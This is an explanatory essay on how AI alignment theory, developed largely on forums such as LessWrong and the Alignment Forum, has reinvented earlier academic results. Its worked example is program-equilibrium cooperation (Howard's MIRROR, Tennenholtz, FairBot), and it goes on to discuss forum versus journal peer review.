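# Why AI alignment theory repeats earlier work, and how it has tried to connect with academia

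## Where alignment theory is written and who writes it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most alignment research today is experimental, which means researchers train a model and measure what it does. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical side of the field, and much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A large part of this theory first appeared outside universities, on web forums and in the reports of small nonprofit institutes. Critics, academic referees and some of the theorists have found that parts of it repeat earlier results from philosophy, economics, statistics or computer science.

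Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that studies how idealized agents should reason, make decisions and trust themselves. A typical question is how a program should judge mathematical claims it cannot yet check, such as whether the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7. The digit is a fixed fact, but no known method would let a computer finish the calculation, and one in ten looks like a sensible answer. Standard probability theory rules that answer out. Its axioms give probability 1 to any claim that follows by logic and probability 0 to any claim that contradicts logic, so the program must choose between 0 and 1 without being able to tell which is right. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that assessed this research in 2016, described the problem, which the field calls "logical uncertainty", as assigning reasonable probabilities to logical statements that take too much computation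 to verify. A related question is how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own, as it would have to do before rewriting itself or building a successor.

Related research agendas have since appeared alongside agent foundations. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research, a research consultancy, listed agency, decision theory, abstraction and the strength of optimization among the subjects of agent foundations. It listed several other agendas as related, including Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of intelligent agents and John Wentworth's work on how a system forms concepts. Arb's researchers went through the year's Alignment Forum posts as well as the papers, since much of the theory exists only as posts.

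### From the Singularity Institute to the Alignment Forum

The oldest of the institutions, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed MIRI), did not start out worried about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found it in 2000, assumed at first that a machine more intelligent than humans would also be more moral, but after looking into the question he concluded that he had been completely wrong. By MIRI's own account, it turned to what it called "the Friendly AI problem" around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building communities of people who cared about existential risk and about reasoning well. It co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit, and in the same period Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a web forum where members post essays and comment and vote on each other's.

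In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made technical research its main work. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the research programme in a technical report in December 2014. According to *Revisions*, MIRI's list of changes to its papers, MIRI gave the report its current title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning.

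MIRI was small, spending $1.65 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy noted that it stood outside mainstream academia and that its work often fell within no academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Partly for that reason, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from academics in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied related questions at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, but agent foundations developed around MIRI and its readers.

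Around 2015 those readers got a dedicated site, the Agent Foundations Forum. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, its replacement, the Alignment Forum, opened as a beta in July 2018 and launched under its full name on 29 October. The founders chose a forum over a journal or conference because they expected it to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. The site shares its software and many of its readers with LessWrong.

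### Where the work has moved

MIRI began the agent foundations research programme but no longer hosts it. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced quickly, they became pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. In a comment on the newsletter, an adviser to the researchers said they had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda, and thought that in the short term an organization would most likely host them as individuals.

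MIRI now works mostly on public communication and policy. MIRI (2025) described a communications team of roughly seven full-time staff and a governance team working on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". The change did not come from lack of money. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, more than four times its 2015 figure. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reported further gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million, which together with the fundraiser had roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI also still writes for academic venues. The same post lists six new papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, all from the governance team. As of early December 2026, the most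 recent posts on MIRI's website are also about governance and the danger of superintelligence.

Alignment theory now comes from independent researchers, short programmes and a few university groups. The largest regular meeting is ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment that began in the summer of 2024 and includes agent foundations among its topics. The organizers expected 150 to 200 people at the third edition, in Berkeley in August 2026 (Iliad, *Announcing*). Participants propose and lead their own sessions, without selection by a programme committee. Iliad also runs a three-week taught course and a three-month research fellowship in London, and it picks applicants by their estimated mathematical strength.

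AFFINE, a newer programme, is even less like a university department. In 2026 it brought thirty participants to a chateau in Bohemia for a seminar on the foundations of alignment. The mentors included Kosoy and Abram Demski, a co-author of several of MIRI's main papers. The organizers wrote afterwards, in *AFFINE a retrospective*, that funding and status push newcomers towards work they can finish in months, and that the field still lacks adequate concepts of mind, values and purpose. They wanted participants to keep the whole problem in view and produce nothing, and they cited as a sign of success the number of whiteboards people filled "instead of writing (or reading) papers". This may well be a good way to find questions, but it is a poor way to find out whether someone has already answered them. The organizers seem aware that they lack contact with universities. In a funding request written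 before the retrospective came out, AFFINE listed working out how to network with academics among its next steps, and mentioned a second seminar scheduled for January.

Some academics have also moved from universities into alignment. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, spent two years on leave at OpenAI and then obtained a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to build a group at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), he invited alignment researchers to send the group their problems and offered it as "a sort of theory consulting shop". He acknowledged that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical and that he had no systematic answer to what theory could add.

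One of the problems Aaronson took up came from Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. If a network's weights were random, it would be an enormous coincidence for its outputs never to be all negative, whatever the input. Christiano conjectured that for any network with this property, there is a short piece of evidence that would let a checker tell it from a random one with, say, 99% confidence. Aaronson doubts this, because a network might have the property for no intelligible reason. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have not settled the conjecture, but they worked out which kinds of random network it makes sense for. Although the question came out of alignment work, specialists in complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) can recognize it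 as an ordinary question in their field.

### How academic publication works

Academics have a standard procedure for deciding whether work is sound and new. An author sends a finished paper to one journal. An editor reads it and may reject it immediately or send it to referees, typically two or three experts on the subject, who usually work unpaid and stay anonymous to the author. In many fields the author is also anonymous to them. The referees report on whether the argument holds, whether it adds anything and whether it is worth publishing in the journal, and the editor decides.

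Journals accept few papers at the first attempt. The good outcome is usually a "revise and resubmit", in which the editor passes on the referees' objections, the author answers them and changes the paper, and the referees review it again, with no guarantee that they will be satisfied. After a rejection the author may try another journal, but only one at a time, so a sound paper can easily take two years or more to be published. This delay is a real drawback in a field whose members think they have little time.

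In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. All authors submit by the same deadline, referees report within a few months, authors can often write a short reply, and the committee then accepts or rejects each paper with little room for revision. Accepted papers appear in the proceedings and count as full publications. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lighter review, and they suit unfinished work. Philosophers use conferences mainly to try out drafts, and their main publications are journal articles.

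Authors can still make their work public earlier, as a preprint or a technical report. A preprint is a version that the author posts on an open server, usually before any referee has seen it. A technical report is a paper that an institute issues on its own authority. The same work often appears in several forms, and MIRI's list of revisions has examples. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented "Cheating Death in Damascus", on decision theory, at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in March 2017, and the version they edited for *The Journal of Philosophy* dates from November 2019. Soares's "The Value Learning Problem" appeared as a technical report in January 2015, at a conference workshop in 2016 and in a book in 2018. MIRI lists Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory" as a working paper from 2010 with an edited version from 2018, and gives no journal or conference for it.

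Formally published work can still be wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of AI predictions in a 2012 volume, and five years later MIRI had to attach a warning that the findings rested on an error in the dataset. Referees rarely redo the data work. They are better placed to notice that a result is old, because they know the literature of their subject. The related-work section of a paper exists largely to help them do this, by naming the closest earlier results and stating what the paper adds. Philosophers tend to do the same in an introduction and footnotes. The section also gives credit and tells readers where to look next, but its main effect may be to make authors search for earlier work. Some forum posts include such a section, but no one rejects a post for lacking one.

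### The charge of reinvention

To reinvent something here means to produce an idea or result that already existed without knowing of the earlier version or crediting it. Critics say that parts of alignment theory are reinventions, and that this happens often enough to indicate a fault in how the field works. This criticism is narrower than some others, and it leaves open how much of the theory is new. It is not an accusation of plagiarism, which requires knowing the source. Independent discovery is nothing to be ashamed of, and Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently.

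Sharing a subject with older work isn't enough to support the charge either. Philosophers have discussed the problem with the digit of pi since at least the 1960s. They call it logical omniscience, because the standard theory treats every reasoner as already knowing everything that follows from its beliefs. A theorist who builds on that discussion to prove something further is doing ordinary research, but one who presents the problem as new and then offers a remedy that philosophers tried and dropped decades ago has reinvented earlier work.

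Repeating earlier work wastes effort. Spending a few months on a theorem that is already in a textbook matters little in a large discipline, but it matters more in agent foundations, where only a handful of people have ever worked full-time. Some of that time is not wasted, since people often understand a result better after deriving it themselves.

Missed results probably do more damage. An idea with a long history usually comes with objections, counterexamples, repaired versions and sometimes a proof that the original goal is impossible. Someone who arrives at the idea alone has only its first version, and may build on it for years before meeting an objection that a specialist could have raised quickly. Specialists also miss out if a forum author improves on the old result, because nothing in the post connects it to what they read and they won't hear about it.

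Crediting earlier work is partly a matter of fairness to whoever did it first. Academics also win posts and grants for work that others cite, so those who find their results under a new name with no citation have little reason to help. Without the citation, later readers cannot trace the idea back and compare the versions.

An expert who opens a paper and finds a familiar result renamed and presented as a breakthrough is likely to stop on the first page and assume that the rest is no better, including any part that is new. Such experts are also the people best able to identify the earlier work, so each one who leaves makes the next reinvention harder to catch. It is difficult to establish how often this has happened. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or wary of working on it for fear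 of association with MIRI. But it attributed this to an idiosyncratic and undiplomatic manner and did not mention reinvention, so its judgement is evidence that the field lost academic readers, but only weak evidence that repeated results drove them away.

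## How to tell a reinvented idea from a new one

The best way to check a charge of reinvention is to compare the two works before asking about missing credit, because a missing citation matters much less if the works differ.

A reader can compare an earlier work with a later one by replacing each author's special terms with plain descriptions, because two fields may have different names for one theorem or use a word like "agent" for different things. The reader can then list what each work defines, assumes and concludes, compare the lists item by item, and check what the later work proves that the earlier one does not. It helps to read the proofs as well as the abstracts, since the assumption that separates two similar theorems sometimes appears only in the proofs.

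A later work can overlap with an earlier one in several ways. It may draw the same conclusion from the same assumptions, in which case it adds at most a clearer proof. It may present the same framework in different notation, so that a reader could translate every definition and theorem of one into the other. (Infra-bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions, is a candidate for this kind of overlap with the older theory of imprecise probability.) New notation can still be worth having if someone uses it to produce further results. Or one result may be a special case or an extension of the other. If a theorem already covers games with any number of players, proving it later for two players adds nothing, but extending a two-player theorem to any number of players would be progress.

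Sometimes two works share only a motivation. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, mentions a program that J. Graaskamp entered in a tournament of repeated games. It was designed to recognize its twin from how its opponent played the first 56 moves. Howard also wanted programs to recognize their twins, but in a game with a single move, where Graaskamp's method is useless. Two authors may also reach the same answer independently, from different assumptions or by different methods. The later author's answer is not new, but the argument may be, and it may convince people who rejected the first author's assumptions.

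### Why a citation is missing

If a later work overlaps with an earlier one but doesn't credit it, the omission is dishonest only if the author knew the earlier work was relevant. The author may instead not have known the earlier work, may have known the idea under another name, or may have judged the work irrelevant.

The published text can look the same in all four cases, so the most useful evidence is in dated drafts, posts and comments. This makes alignment theory easier to study than most fields, because so much of its early discussion is still online. Authors who did not know the earlier work tend to spend effort on questions it had settled, or to make mistakes it would have prevented, and some of them later say that they have found it. An author who knew the idea under another name usually credits a different source, or uses a term that can be traced to one. If the author judged the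 work irrelevant, a comment or a reply to a referee may explain why. Claiming that an author left the work out on purpose requires positive evidence, such as an earlier draft that cites it, or an odd example or error that appears in both texts. If there is no evidence of any of these kinds, the reason for the omission is unknown.

### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

Programs that read each other's source code make a good test case because LessWrong authors repeated part of the earlier work on them, added to it, and left a public record of what they knew at the time.

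The game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose to cooperate or defect, neither seeing the other's choice, and they play only once. Howard used these payoffs, with Row's first in each pair:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting scores one point more. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway. He reasoned that two rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, as two good students doing the same sum reach the same answer, so each should choose as if choosing for both. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out, is that one player's choice has no effect on the other's.

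Howard avoided this dispute by replacing the players with programs that receive each other's source code before they move. He took the idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. If both programs simulate each other, each simulation contains another and neither finishes. Howard's program, MIRROR, avoids this by comparing its opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

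A program can contain its own full text by a standard trick. It consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks, and the instructions check whether the opponent's code has exactly this form. Howard printed a working version in BASIC. He then imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. A defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each copy of MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each defector, for a total of 13.

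In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) used the same kind of program, but he had in mind software agents that act for their users on the internet. He defined a program equilibrium as a choice of one program for each player, where no player can gain by switching programs while the others keep theirs. Two copies of the copy-checking program are in equilibrium because if one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

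Tennenholtz then proved a more general theorem, for games with any number of players. The other players can hold each player down to a certain payoff, however well that player responds. If an outcome gives every player at least this payoff, and the players can reach it by randomizing independently, some program equilibrium produces it. All players submit the same program, which plays its part in the outcome if the other programs match and punishes any single player whose program differs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this payoff is 1, so even a lopsided outcome can be an equilibrium. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other defects half the time, they get 1 and 2.5 on average.

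For the prisoner's dilemma alone, Tennenholtz's result repeats Howard's. The economist Mikio Nakayama made the same comparison in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, writing that Tennenholtz's program has "essentially the same ability" as Howard's. But the definition of equilibrium and the general theorem are Tennenholtz's own. It is unclear whether Tennenholtz had read Howard's 1988 paper. He mentions "Howard and Danielson" once, in a remark on conditional moves, but names no work by either and refers readers to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* for an overview. He may have meant Nigel Howard, a different game theorist who also wrote about the prisoner's dilemma.

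Academics reinvent things too. As his paper was about to go to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, and he added a one-sentence note to say so.

Howard himself pointed out a weakness in MIRROR. If someone copies his listing and adds a few spaces, the new program recognizes its own copies but defects against his. He called cooperating with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation "a genuine problem". One of his suggestions was to compare only the subroutine that plays the game. Nakayama went further and described programs that cooperate with all their "kin", for example every version of a common ancestor with redundant instructions added. He could not extend this to all programs that behave alike, because Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether two programs do.

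### Cooperation by proof

In a 2010 LessWrong post, Vladimir Slepnev got around this obstacle with a program that looks for a mathematical proof about its opponent and defects if it finds none, so it does not have to settle every case. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed the idea at a MIRI workshop and named the program FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot reads its opponent's code and searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs and proofs. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

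The outcome is less clear when FairBot meets another FairBot. Both could cooperate, or both could find no proof and defect, and at first sight either outcome is consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles which one occurs. By this theorem, if PA proves "□S implies S", where □S means "PA has a proof of S", then PA proves S. So PA can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the implication sounds harmless for any S.

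To prove Löb's theorem, logicians construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L implies S". Suppose L has a proof. Then PA can also prove that L has a proof, and combining these gives a proof of S. So PA proves "□L implies □S". If PA also proves "□S implies S", then it proves "□L implies S". This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It can therefore prove □L, and S follows.

Suppose two people each write a FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

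1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate. PA can establish this from the code, so it proves "□A implies B". In the same way it proves "□B implies A".
2. Together these give "□A and □B imply A and B".
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each half, so "□(A and B)" implies "□A and □B".
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves "□(A and B) implies A and B".
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so PA proves "A and B".

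The proofs that the two programs are looking for therefore exist, and both cooperate. No matching argument leads to defection, because FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof, and PA cannot prove that a search will fail. That would require proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind cannot do. A real program has to stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues noted that a bounded version of Löb's theorem gives the same outcome if the search limit is high enough, and Critch later worked out such a version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

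The two programs don't need to have the same text. They can be in different programming languages and, within limits, use different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues corrected this with a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs a stronger system, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails. They also showed that some test of this kind is unavoidable, because in the class of programs they studied, any program that bases its choice only on the opponent's action toward it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, will also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator.

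With the names removed, the three works line up like this:

| | When the program cooperates | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | The opponent's text is identical | Copies cooperate, and a small group of other programs cannot exploit them |
| Tennenholtz | The opponent's text is identical | Cooperation is an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in larger games |
| Barasz and colleagues | PA proves that the opponent cooperates | Differently written programs cooperate, and neither can be exploited |

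FairBot is a substantial extension because it solves a version of the problem that Howard left open. The result shows what is possible in principle. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their set-up was artificial, especially in its perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and that the searches might take impractically long. Other researchers have still used the result. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the FairBot argument in an appendix.

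PrudentBot has a precursor that Barasz and colleagues do not cite. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the philosopher Peter Danielson favoured a rule he called reciprocal cooperation. Under this rule, you cooperate if the other player would cooperate if you did and would defect if you didn't, and otherwise you defect. PrudentBot follows nearly the same rule, except that it acts on what it can prove about the other player. Barasz and colleagues seem to have reached this rule independently, but this isn't certain. They cite Tennenholtz, whose paper mentions Danielson, so they may have missed the reference or thought it irrelevant.

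### What the LessWrong authors knew

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, first wrote about the subject in *Reformalizing PD* (2009). It describes a tournament between programs that can read each other's source code, presents this as one of "a couple new twists" on the prisoner's dilemma, and mentions no earlier work. In his solution, a program starts with a fixed block of code that cooperates if the opponent's program starts with the same block. This is close to Howard's suggestion of comparing only the relevant subroutine, so Slepnev had repeated the improvement as well as the original idea.

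A second post that year, *Freaky Fairness* (2009), extended the approach to many players. Slepnev traced his interest to an "offhand remark" by Yudkowsky about AIs that know each other's source code. His program checks for exact copies and punishes everyone else, much as Tennenholtz's does, but he made the stronger claim that even a group of players could not gain by deviating together. A reader showed in *Freaky unfairness* that this was wrong, and Slepnev added a correction in 2011. In the comments on the original post, Wei Dai described some of his earlier ideas about merging AIs as an attempt to reinvent parts of cooperative game theory.

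Slepnev moved to proofs in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). He credited Yudkowsky with the strategy he was formalizing, and wrote that until then "we" had known only how to make it work through symmetry, "also known as quining", a programmer's term for code that reproduces its own text. He warned that his proof might be wrong, as he had studied the logic for only four days. In 2012 he began to turn the forum's results into an academic paper, and posted a draft as *Loebian cooperation version 2*. Its first theorem is the copy-checking result, with essentially Tennenholtz's proof and no citation. A reader mentioned the general theorem about which outcomes can be equilibria, which the reader knew as a textbook fact about repeated games. Slepnev replied that the version for programs was "another result of mine", meaning *Freaky Fairness*.

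Later that year Slepnev was looking for work on decisions with limited computing time when he came across a paper on the same idea by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* (2012) announced the find and listed Tennenholtz's paper and two later ones, including Fortnow's, but not Howard's. Slepnev had searched for earlier work before, and so had the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire at his request, but both had looked for "quining cooperation" or something like it, and academics called the subject "program equilibrium". Slepnev wrote that the episode had given him "a mini-crisis of faith, and a new appreciation of academia".

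This is good evidence that he did not know the work. The posts cover three years, they contain an error that someone who had read the literature would have been more likely to avoid, and he reported the discovery himself, despite the embarrassment. His response to some other papers that cited Tennenholtz is also an example of judging work irrelevant. He replied that they did not focus on computation or quining and that he expected little from papers of that type.

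By June 2013, alignment researchers had found the earlier work. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post announcing the joint paper, LaVictoire wrote that people had known the copy-checking program "since at least the 1980s", and credited Slepnev with FairBot. The paper cites Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz on its second page and explains why their programs are too restrictive. Knowing this work let LaVictoire and his coauthors state precisely what was new in theirs.

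### Whether convergence is a good sign

People disagree about whether rediscovering a result that academics already have shows that outsiders are on the right track. One reader of Slepnev's announcement described such discoveries as "instant vindication", but also felt silly after working out things that a search would have turned up. Slepnev used the overlap to defend updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations. He argued that cooperating with an identical agent is a simple special case of UDT, and that academics were writing mathematical papers about it.

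Convergence is some evidence in an idea's favour when the idea was a matter of judgement. Nobody had to model the prisoner's dilemma with programs that read each other's code. Howard came to it from a philosophical argument about rationality, Tennenholtz from internet commerce and Slepnev from speculation about future AI, so the model is probably not just a product of one group's preoccupations. The same goes for the problem of brittle cooperation. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) takes its own logical approach to programs that reason about each other, and it was submitted in December 2010, the year of Slepnev's post on proofs. Its method differs from FairBot's, and Barasz and colleagues objected that it often yields several solutions or none.

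Such agreement counts for more when the authors worked independently. In the comments on *Freaky Fairness*, Slepnev quoted at length from a textbook by Binmore, who had given Howard the idea of players who can read each other's code. The passage is about the value of simple models and does not mention source code, so Slepnev probably didn't take the idea from it. But he had learned game theory from one of the people who started this line of work, which makes the agreement a little less impressive.

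Independent rediscovery adds very little support to a theorem that already has a correct proof. It also doesn't support the rest of a research programme that includes the theorem. Howard and Tennenholtz got their programs to cooperate without UDT, so a sceptic could fairly conclude that UDT is unnecessary for this purpose.

Whether the repeated effort was a waste depends on how much work it took and how easy it was to avoid. The copy-checking theorem takes a paragraph to prove, so repeating it wasted little effort. More effort was lost on the mistaken theorem about groups of players, and Tennenholtz had published a correct theorem about single deviators five years earlier. But Slepnev can hardly be blamed for not looking, since he and LaVictoire had both searched for earlier work without success.

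Rediscovering a result suggests that researchers can find what specialists found, which may be a reason to expect new results from them later. In this case one followed within about a year. Rediscovery is weaker evidence for their programme, because a funder is paying for results that would not otherwise exist. By that measure FairBot counts but the copy-checking theorem does not. After this rediscovery came to light, Slepnev also searched for earlier versions of the next few results about UDT. He found none, but said he was not confident the results were new and asked another reader to search too.

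## Publishing on forums without referees

Slepnev and his readers took three years to find out that academics already studied cooperation between programs. An obvious explanation is that no referee saw his posts. If a lack of referees is the main reason alignment theorists repeat earlier work, refereed fields should do so much less, and adding review to the forums should help.

### From draft to reception

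Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and write a post. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how the site's members discuss AI risk, reports that moderators read every newcomer's first contribution to check its quality and fit with the site's standards. Later posts appear immediately. Some authors first collect detailed comments on a private draft, but they choose the readers themselves, and nobody else sees the readers' objections.

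The Alignment Forum is harder to get into. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says that an author needs "significant trust" from members, and that the suggested way to earn it is to post a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. Non-members can submit posts for consideration, according to a comment on *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* The membership rule keeps the discussion readable for members, but a professor who has worked on decision theory for thirty years still starts as an outsider.

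Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes of members with a high score count more. Votes don't include reasons, so an author can't tell whether readers found the post true, new, useful or just enjoyable. Readers who haven't seen an idea before won't vote a post down for repeating it, and a clear account of an old idea may deserve their votes anyway.

Comments are more informative, but they come from whoever feels like commenting. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi (2021), in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, admitted that he tended to comment on posts close to his own research, or to write down ideas that a post had prompted. He thought this quite different from the review an author can get, with luck, in an established field. The readership is also skewed toward computing. *From paperclips to bombs* puts the share of LessWrong members who work in that field at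 56.5%. If an author repeats a result from computer science, there is a fair chance that some reader will recognize it, but the chance is probably lower for a result from economics or philosophy.

Unlike journal papers, forum posts aren't expected to include a section on related work, and no assigned expert reviews them or requires revisions. An author can ignore a comment that names an earlier paper and leave the post unchanged. Academics are also unlikely to find the post later through references in other papers. The short post *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that there was no easy support for citing either site in academic work.

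### What the Forum's founders expected

The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a journal or a conference, but that the internet had made a forum look more promising. *Welcome and FAQ*, the Forum's guide for new readers, lists as advantages immediate publication, easy sharing and "distributed rating of quality", which it equates with peer review.

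This argument has some merit. A journal paper gets two or three referees, whereas any number of people can read a post, their objections are public, and the author can answer the same day. LessWrong readers caught Slepnev's false theorem about groups of players, for example. The founders also thought that alignment researchers had not yet settled on their basic concepts. Similarly, John Wentworth replied to Shimi that much of the work on the forums explores half-formed ideas, which people can only discuss if they tolerate imperfect details. He still wanted authors to be able to ask for a much harsher review once they were confident of a result.

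Another argument for publishing on forums is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. This is a better argument for experiments on the latest models than for alignment theory. A theorem about idealized agents will be just as true in three months, and publishing it sooner adds little if it was already in a textbook.

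The founders of a new journal, *Alignment*, take a much less favourable view of the forums. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they describe peer review as a public good that is in short supply because individual reviewers get little out of it, and they say that some kinds of alignment work have no suitable pool of reviewers. In a later post, they called the feedback on preprints and forums extremely uneven and wrote that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. One would expect this from people arguing for a journal, but the replies to Shimi give them some support. When he asked which posts deserved a review, one contributor offered a post that had never received any feedback, and another offered a little-noticed summary of his own published paper.

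Both sets of founders may be right about different posts. A popular post may well get more scrutiny than most journal papers. But many readers with similar training are likely to miss the same earlier work, and one reader from the relevant field is more useful for finding it than fifty from another field.

### Studies of the field's publishing habits

Researchers have studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge, though reinvention was not their main focus. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the community develops and maintains itself by analysing four of its activities: online community-building (through forums and career advice), forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They open with the example of a student who joins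 a campus group, finds the forums, is led by what she reads on them to take a job at a technology company, and keeps reading research on the forums.

If that is how people enter the field, an alignment theorist's friends, colleagues and critics may all have read the same things. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than a small academic speciality. The study also covers far more than alignment theory.

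In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which he checked for five practices. One was independent verification, meaning a replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break the system. None of the ten papers cited any for its central claim, though with so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that do could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations substantively. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

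These results are only loosely related to reinvention. All ten papers come from experimental areas such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and interpretability, and none from agent foundations. An independent replication would show whether a finding holds, not whether it is new. There is also no comparison group, so mainstream machine learning papers might do no better.

The larger surveys mostly leave the forums out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed only peer-reviewed research. It acknowledged that this excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that a comprehensive analysis would need to study their content in detail. A data-driven survey of the alignment literature by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, summarized in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), found five clusters of work, one of them foundational theory. These clusters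 show which authors write about similar things, but measuring reinvention would require sampling posts, looking for earlier versions of each idea and recording whether the author cited them.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship across more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from major conferences. It excludes preprints, partly because they have not gone through peer review. Authors in each field worked mostly with others in the same field, with only fragile links between the two. So two groups of researchers can stay apart even when referees review their papers. However, the study measures co-authorship, and researchers can read and cite each other without writing a paper together.

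Some academics link reinvention directly to where people publish. Transformer reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They say that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, don't engage with mainstream academic venues and therefore tend to rediscover existing methods. These researchers have a stake in the matter, but they do know the older methods.

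The same article lists three reasons safety researchers outside academia had given David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, for not publishing in the usual venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first two reasons complicate the causal claim, because avoiding referees and repeating old results may both come from having little contact with universities. Someone who doesn't want to talk to academics and has little experience of their papers would probably miss earlier work even if a referee were going to review their own.

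### Attempts to add review

LessWrong's own attempt at reviewing posts is the annual LessWrong Review, in which members nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. *Review Voting Thread*, which the organizers posted halfway through the second round, describes a good review as one that sets the post in a broader conversation and covers its contributions, its flaws and the work still to do. Such a review could also point out an older version of the idea. Reviewing a post properly can take days, much longer than the minute it takes to nominate one. When the thread was posted, members had nominated 121 posts but written only 51 reviews, compared with 118 reviews the year before.

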